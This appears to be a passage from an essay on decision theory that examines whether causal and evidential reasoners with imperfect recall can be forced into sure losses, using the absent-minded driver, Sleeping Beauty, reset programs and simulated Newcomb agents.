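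The cause is that halfing would require the driver with the fair coin, if he learned that he was at the first junction, to lower his probability that the coin will send him onward to 1/3, even though the coin is fair and he hasn't tossed it. A driver who used the coin's known chance here would no longer be a strict halfer. If he kept the halfer's odds about which junction he is at, continuing with probability 0.743 would be a stable policy for him in the original problem. Its expected value in advance is about $1.32, less than 2 cents below that of the best policy.

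A coin doesn't give the halfing driver a stable choice as it can the man in Damascus, even though nobody can predict how it lands. This alone doesn't help a seller much, because a predictable loss requires a predictable choice, and CDT doesn't recommend one here. In a draft, Schwarz tries to recover 2/3 by letting the driver's present choice determine what he does at every junction. That seems to bring back the link between separate decisions that a causal reasoner is supposed to ignore.

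### Evidential reasoners and coloured rooms

With halfing, EDT gets the driver's problem right. The present choice is evidence about both junctions, and halfing leaves each route with its advance probability, so the value of continuing with probability p is 4p − 3p² both on the road and in the bar. This is highest at p = 2/3. Schwarz found that with thirding the value becomes 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about p = 0.53. Only trips that reach the second junction have a nonzero payoff, so thirding counts their payoffs twice and divides by the average number of junctions per trip. The driver therefore maximises his average payoff per junction instead of per trip.

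Briggs (2009) argues more generally, in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, that causal reasoners should use the rule that leads to thirding, and evidential reasoners the rule that leads to halfing. On tails, Beauty faces the waking bet twice, so a sound policy must count the tails payoff twice. A thirder does this by making tails twice as probable as heads. An evidential reasoner does it by doubling the stakes on tails, because she expects to make the same choice on both days. Either method protects Beauty from Hitchcock's bets, but a causal halfer uses neither, so the bets guarantee her a loss.

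Suppose a bet offered at each waking loses 30 on heads and pays 10 on tails. An evidential thirder expects to choose the same way at both tails wakings, so she counts 20 on tails. She gives tails probability 2/3, so she expects to gain 3.33 and accepts. On Sunday, when she gives heads and tails equal probability, she also accepts a bet that pays 25 on heads and loses 24 on tails, because she expects to gain 0.50. Together, the bets lose her 5 on heads and 4 on tails.

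Conitzer found that Briggs's proof depends on Beauty having the same information each time she wakes. In his variant she wakes on both days, in a room whose colour she can see. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

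| Monday's room, then Tuesday's | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sleep | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four sequences include a white room, each exactly once, so halfers and thirders should agree that each of those three has probability 1/3. A causal reasoner values a 2/3 chance of receiving 33 at 22, so she won't pay 24. An evidential reasoner takes her acceptance as evidence that she also accepts in black rooms, since only the colour differs. This gives her a 2/3 chance of gaining 18 and a 1/3 chance of losing 24, an average gain of 4, so she accepts.

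She mistakenly counts the bets she would win in a black room but not the ones she would lose there. She loses money in a black room only in the black-grey sequence, which she has ruled out by seeing white. Before the experiment, she would have included that sequence and found that always accepting the waking bet loses 3 on average.

Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in white rooms is evidence about her choice in black ones. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable, because if Kim is kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. The argument also needs only one case in which the link is clear, such as one where a brain examination shows that room colour has no effect on how Beauty decides. Conitzer then removes the amnesia by waking two psychological twins in separate rooms and having them bet from a joint account, and they still lose money.

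Forgetting therefore exposes EDT to a sure loss, even with the belief rule that suits it best, while the causal thirder refuses the bet. Yudkowsky was looking for the opposite result. Conitzer notes that an evidential reasoner might restrict EDT to cases like Newcomb's, where the act is evidence about something other than similar decisions, though it is unclear whether anyone can make that restriction coherent.

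### The case for 0.53

Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that the driver should continue with probability 0.53, and that this is the only solution that protects him from a sure loss. They divide each route into two times, which are equally likely to be the present. When the driver sees a junction, he learns that he hasn't already turned off toward the disastrous area. This is new information, contrary to the usual description of the puzzle, and ordinary updating on it gives him the same odds about his location as thirding. He then picks the probability of continuing that maximises his expected payoff, assuming that he uses the same probability at both junctions and that it also determines those odds.

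The proof concerns a bet offered to the driver in the bar and another offered at every junction, both on whether he ends up somewhere safe, meaning home or the motel. He is protected from a certain loss on every such pair of bets if and only if his odds on safety double when he sees a junction. A halfer's odds stay the same, so some pair of these bets guarantees him a loss.

But the proof restricts what the driver believes and leaves open how he drives. If he continues with probability 2/3, then while he is in the bar his odds of being safe are 2 to 1. At a junction, thirding makes him 4/5 sure that he is safe, so his odds double to 4 to 1. Because they double, the causal thirder who keeps to 2/3 is just as well protected from these bets.

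Milano and Perea get 0.53 as the only answer by treating bets and driving differently. When the driver considers a bet, he looks only at that one, because he has no immediate control over what he accepts at the other junction. When he chooses how to drive, he chooses for both junctions at once. If he chose his driving for one junction at a time, 2/3 would be stable. Considering both bets together would double the stakes as well as the odds, and a bookie could exploit him like any other evidential thirder. Milano and Perea defend the joint choice of how to drive by saying that the driver is the same person at both junctions, with the same powers of reasoning, and would reach the same conclusion each time, but this seems to apply equally well to his bets.

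Milano and Perea also accept that 2/3 is the best policy in advance, but they conclude that the driver can't rationally commit himself to either 2/3 or 0.53. If he binds himself to 2/3, he will regret it at the first junction, and binding himself to 0.53 makes no sense in the bar. If he must choose in advance, he should choose 2/3, and if he is free to choose on the road, he should use 0.53. That freedom costs him nearly 6 cents a trip, so by his own calculation in the bar, a device that held him to 2/3 would be worth buying for a nickel.

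## Losing through forgetting alone

Two months before Yudkowsky asked his question, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor posted a theorem on the same forum that supports his guess that the answer is no. Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves Piccione and Rubinstein's result, that the best advance policy is stable for CDT with thirding, for any agent that has no memory and randomizes afresh at every choice. The archive lists a comment under Yudkowsky's post, dated the next day, that links to the theorem.

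### Why the best policy is always stable

In Taylor's setting, an agent passes through states until it reaches a final one, which has a fixed value. In each state it observes something, and its policy gives the probability of each act based on that observation alone. It draws a new act each time, even if it has made the same observation before. The expected number of steps must be finite. The driver's problem is a small example with two junctions that look the same. Larger examples can include several observations, so a single policy can cover both a bet on Sunday and a bet on waking.

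To see why the theorem holds, suppose that after some observation a policy sometimes chooses act B, although act A looks better to a causal reasoner who uses thirding. Now change the policy so that it chooses A instead of B on a small extra fraction ε of visits. The chance that this affects two visits on the same trip is only of order ε², so the change in advance value is very nearly the gain from switching each visit alone, added up over all the visits the agent expects to make. Thirding weights the visits by the same expected numbers. So if the causal reasoner sees a gain in switching to A, the new policy has a higher advance value, and the original can't have been the best.

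If the agent can refuse every bet at no cost, the best policy has an advance value of at least zero. A seller therefore can't use forgetting alone to force a causal thirder into a sure loss, as long as the thirder's random draws are independent.

The converse fails, because a stable policy may be far from the best. In a 2022 paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which policies are stable. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, a policy is stable for CDT with thirding exactly when a tiny shift toward any single act would bring no gain proportional to the size of the shift. That condition holds where the advance value is highest, but it can also hold at lower local maxima and even at local minima.

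*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* has an example in which an agent wins 5 only by going left, then going right at a place it can't tell apart from the first, and then making one further choice correctly. It can also take a middle option, which earns nothing. Always taking the middle option is stable because no single departure wins the prize. If the agent instead went left and right with a small probability ε/2 each, it would gain 5ε²/4 on average. The causal calculation misses this gain because the gain requires two departures on one trip. The best policy earns 1.25 on average.

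An evidential reasoner who uses halfing would leave the middle option because he considers changing both choices together. Oesterheld and Conitzer found that every policy stable for him is also stable for the causal thirder, but some policies stable for the thirder are not stable for him. He can still get stuck when the choices follow different observations. In the same game, he may settle for a policy that earns 1.

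Wei Dai gave a simpler example by changing the driver's payoffs. Exiting at the first junction pays $1, exiting at the second pays nothing, and passing both pays $2, so the driver should obviously always continue. But if he expects to exit at every junction, he is certain that he is at the first one. Exiting there pays $1, whereas if he continued, he would exit at the second and get nothing. Always exiting is therefore stable, although always continuing would earn him $2. Dai thought this conclusion was plainly crazy.

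With these payoffs, the advance value of continuing with probability p is 1 − p + 2p². It is lowest at p = 1/4, where it is 87.5 cents. The slope there is zero, so the worst policy is stable too. Cooper and colleagues found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one of whom decides twice, with her memory wiped in between. In one version, the best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88 and the worst is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, and both are stable.

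Taylor compares this to games between players who want the same thing. Each may be doing the best she can given what the others do, even though they would all be better off if they all switched. The driver is in this position with himself. He can avoid it if he can plan ahead, because a causal reasoner in the bar will decide always to continue and will see no reason to change his mind on the road. He is stuck with the bad policy only if he arrives at the junction already expecting to exit.

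### Paying to avoid a bigger bill

Dai's driver only misses out on a dollar, but with other payoffs the same mistake loses money. Suppose an agent gets the same offer on two occasions that he can't tell apart, and a machine counts his purchases and bills him at the end. Never buying costs nothing, buying once costs $2, and buying twice costs $1.

If he expects to buy on the other occasion, he loses $1 in total by buying now and $2 by refusing, so he buys. Always buying is stable, and it loses $1 for certain. The seller doesn't need to predict anything or know which occasion it is. Forgetting is essential, because an agent who could remember would refuse the first offer and then have no reason to accept the second. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* proves that thirding protects a causal reasoner, but the proof requires payoffs that add up across occasions. It doesn't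 apply here because the cost of one purchase depends on whether he makes the other.

But never buying is also stable, because a single purchase would cost $2. CDT allows the loss without requiring it, and what the agent does depends on his starting expectations. If he thinks he will buy on the other occasion with probability b, buying now costs him 2 − b dollars on average, and refusing costs him 2b. Buying looks better only when b is above 2/3. If he starts at even odds and deliberates in the gradual way Skyrms described, he will end up refusing.

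With two occasions, the seller can bring that threshold closer to 1/2 by charging more for a single purchase, but he can't bring it below 1/2 while two purchases still cost something. He can with three occasions. Suppose one purchase costs $10, two cost $2 and three cost $1. An agent who starts at even odds thinks there is a 1/4 chance that he buys on neither of the other occasions, a 1/2 chance that he buys on one and a 1/4 chance that he buys on both. Buying now would add $10 to the bill in the first case, save $8 in the second and save $1 in the third, for an average saving of $1.75, so he leans toward buying. Buying still looks better than refusing as he becomes surer that he will buy, and he ends up buying all three times and losing $1. He would end up refusing only if he started with a probability of buying below about 0.38.

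This comes close to what Yudkowsky asked for. Nobody predicts the agent, and he has all the fresh random numbers he wants. However, a defender of CDT can add a rule that an agent should choose the best of the stable policies, which here is never to buy. Taylor's theorem guarantees that this rule selects a best policy whenever one exists. But the rule requires more of the agent than CDT does, because he controls only one purchase on each occasion, and an updateless agent is the kind that compares whole policies. The rule can also be hard to follow in larger problems. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable policy reaches a given advance value, so no known method can do this efficiently in every case. Repeated small improvements can lead to a stable policy much more easily, but that policy may be a poor one.

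Schwarz's defence of the causal halfer, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, would also excuse this buyer, because given that he buys on the other occasions, he would lose more by refusing on this one. That seems a weak excuse, since he could have expected to refuse every time, and then he would have had no reason to buy.

Korzukhin's *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a sure loss for causal thirders in a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. Since Hitchcock's bets already guarantee a loss for causal halfers, Korzukhin concludes that CDT itself is at fault, because it lets the values of impossible outcomes influence a decision. This fits the repeat buyer well, since he keeps buying to avoid the bill for a missed purchase even though he is certain to buy every time.

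If Korzukhin's agent can randomize afresh and refuse every bet for free, Taylor's theorem implies that he also has a stable policy that avoids the loss. A commenter on Taylor's post cites Korzukhin's paper for examples where policies other than the best one are stable. Korzukhin's paper therefore adds to the evidence that a causal thirder may lose money through forgetting, but it probably doesn't show that he has to.

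### When the random numbers repeat

Taylor's theorem no longer protects the agent if its random draws aren't independent. Suppose the agent is a computer program that chooses left or right on two occasions, and someone restores it to the same saved state before each choice. The saved state includes the seed that determines its random numbers, so the program makes the same choice both times. With each choice, it can buy a $1 ticket that pays $10 if the two choices differ.

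A causal reasoner treats the other choice as fixed. If it thinks left and right are equally likely on the other occasion, it sees a 50% chance that the choices will differ, whichever way it goes now. The ticket seems to be worth $5, so it buys one. It does the same on the other occasion, the choices match, and it loses $2.

Unlike the repeat buyer, this program has no safe policy that it would stick to under CDT. As with the two cities, at least one ticket looks worth buying now, whatever the program expects to do on the other occasion, and even if it expects to refuse both tickets. A program using EDT refuses the tickets because its choice on each occasion is conclusive evidence about its choice on the other, and one using UDT refuses because a policy of buying costs $2 and never pays out.

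The other choice has the same role as Death's appointment book. Death's entry matches the man's choice because Death can foresee even a random choice, and the program's two choices match because they come from the same seed. If the program drew a new random number for each choice, the choices would differ half the time and the two tickets together would earn $8 on average.

The choices don't have to match every time, just as Death's predictions don't have to be perfect. A ticket that pays $3 loses money on average if the choices match more than two times in three. An amnesiac without a coin might repeat his choice that often if nothing around him has changed. A coin would let him avoid the loss, but he might not use it, for the reason Oesterheld and Conitzer gave for their own buyer.

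Whether resetting the seed counts as just limiting memory depends on the agent. An ordinary program stores the state of its random number generator in memory, so a full reset includes it. Nobody has to predict the program or read its random numbers. But forgetting a choice doesn't normally force an agent to repeat it. The driver can forget the first junction completely and still toss a coin at the second, and the result will be independent of the first choice. Resetting the seed removes this independence as well as the memory. Yudkowsky ruled out anyone who could read the agent's random numbers, apparently because he wanted them to be useful to the agent. The reset program seems to meet the wording of his conditions, but it brings back much of what he was trying to exclude.

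Before the program chooses, it doesn't know whether the seed will send it left or right, so it is correct to give each direction a probability of one half on the other occasion. It also knows that the two choices will match. The mistake, if there is one, is to hold the other choice fixed while imagining a change to this one. A defender of CDT can say that this is what causal reasoning means. The present choice doesn't cause the other, so if the program went right when the seed led to left, the other choice would still be left. But the program never goes right when the seed leads to left, so the $10 prize that persuades it to buy is another impossible outcome of the kind Korzukhin describes.

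The program might try to avoid the mistake by counting "use the random number generator" as a separate option. It would then calculate that a ticket is worthless with that option, because the generator gives the same result both times. But if it expects to use the generator on the other occasion, going left now with a ticket still seems to gain $4, so it would not use the generator.

### Copies and simulations

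A program restored to an earlier state is much like two identical programs that can't communicate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working on a paper about how to exploit causal reasoners, proposed a similar scheme without a predictor. In it, a clever human bookie takes money from several very similar causal reasoners by exploiting their inability to coordinate.

Someone described a similar game in reply to *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, a question Abram Demski posted on LessWrong. A large group of causal reasoners each choose one of two answers, one of which pays $1. Everyone who gave the more popular answer then loses $2, and everyone who gave the other gains $2. If they all reason in the same way, they give the same answer and lose at least $1 each, although each of them acts as if it could escape the majority. According to the reply, the players might start to split about evenly after enough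 rounds, and the game would stop making money. If they tossed independent coins, they would split about evenly from the start. The gains and losses of $2 would then nearly cancel, and the bookie would pay out about 50 cents per player. The bookie therefore needs the agents to break ties in the same way, as well as to be similar.

A predictor can also work by copying the agent. Cooper and colleagues discuss the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can't tell whether it is the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Suppose the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the money the real agent will receive. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. A causal reasoner therefore expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box instead of both, so CDT now agrees with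 EDT.

Simulating the agent turns a problem about prediction into one about forgetting, because the real agent has no memory of the simulation. Taylor includes Newcomb's problem among her examples for this reason, assuming that the predictor runs a copy of the agent. We can treat Death in Damascus the same way. If Death's simulation uses separate random numbers, Death can't foresee a coin toss and the ticket is a good buy. If it shares the man's random numbers, the man always dies, and his problem has the same structure as the reset program's. This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that the money comes from Death's knowledge of the random numbers.

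He had also wondered whether an agent's beliefs about where it is in the story could produce the false prediction he needed. A variant of Adversarial Offer from Cooper and colleagues suggests that these beliefs matter less than whether the buyer and the predictor's simulation of the buyer share random numbers. The boxes still cost $1 each, but the predictor puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random one if it takes neither. If the two use separate random numbers, the buyer does best to pick a box at random, but if they share them, any box the buyer takes will be empty, so the buyer should take neither.

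A buyer who follows CDT can't settle on taking neither box. If he expects to take neither, each box has an even chance of holding $3. A box is then worth $1.50 to him if he is real, and he has nothing to gain or lose if he is the simulation. So he will want to buy one unless he is certain that he is the simulation.

Demski had asked how sure losses for CDT relate to problems in which agents don't know where they are. His later argument, in which a bookie profits when the causal and evidential expectations of an act differ, suggests part of an answer. When the driver draws afresh from a policy he already knows, the result at one junction is no evidence about the result at the other, so the two expectations agree and the bookie can't profit from him. For the reset program, the chance that its choices differ is one half on the causal calculation and zero on the evidential one, so the bookie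 can make money without predicting anything. Demski's bookie can't profit from the buyer who always buys, because the two calculations differ only about what would happen if he refused, and he is certain that he won't. That buyer loses his dollar to the original seller instead.
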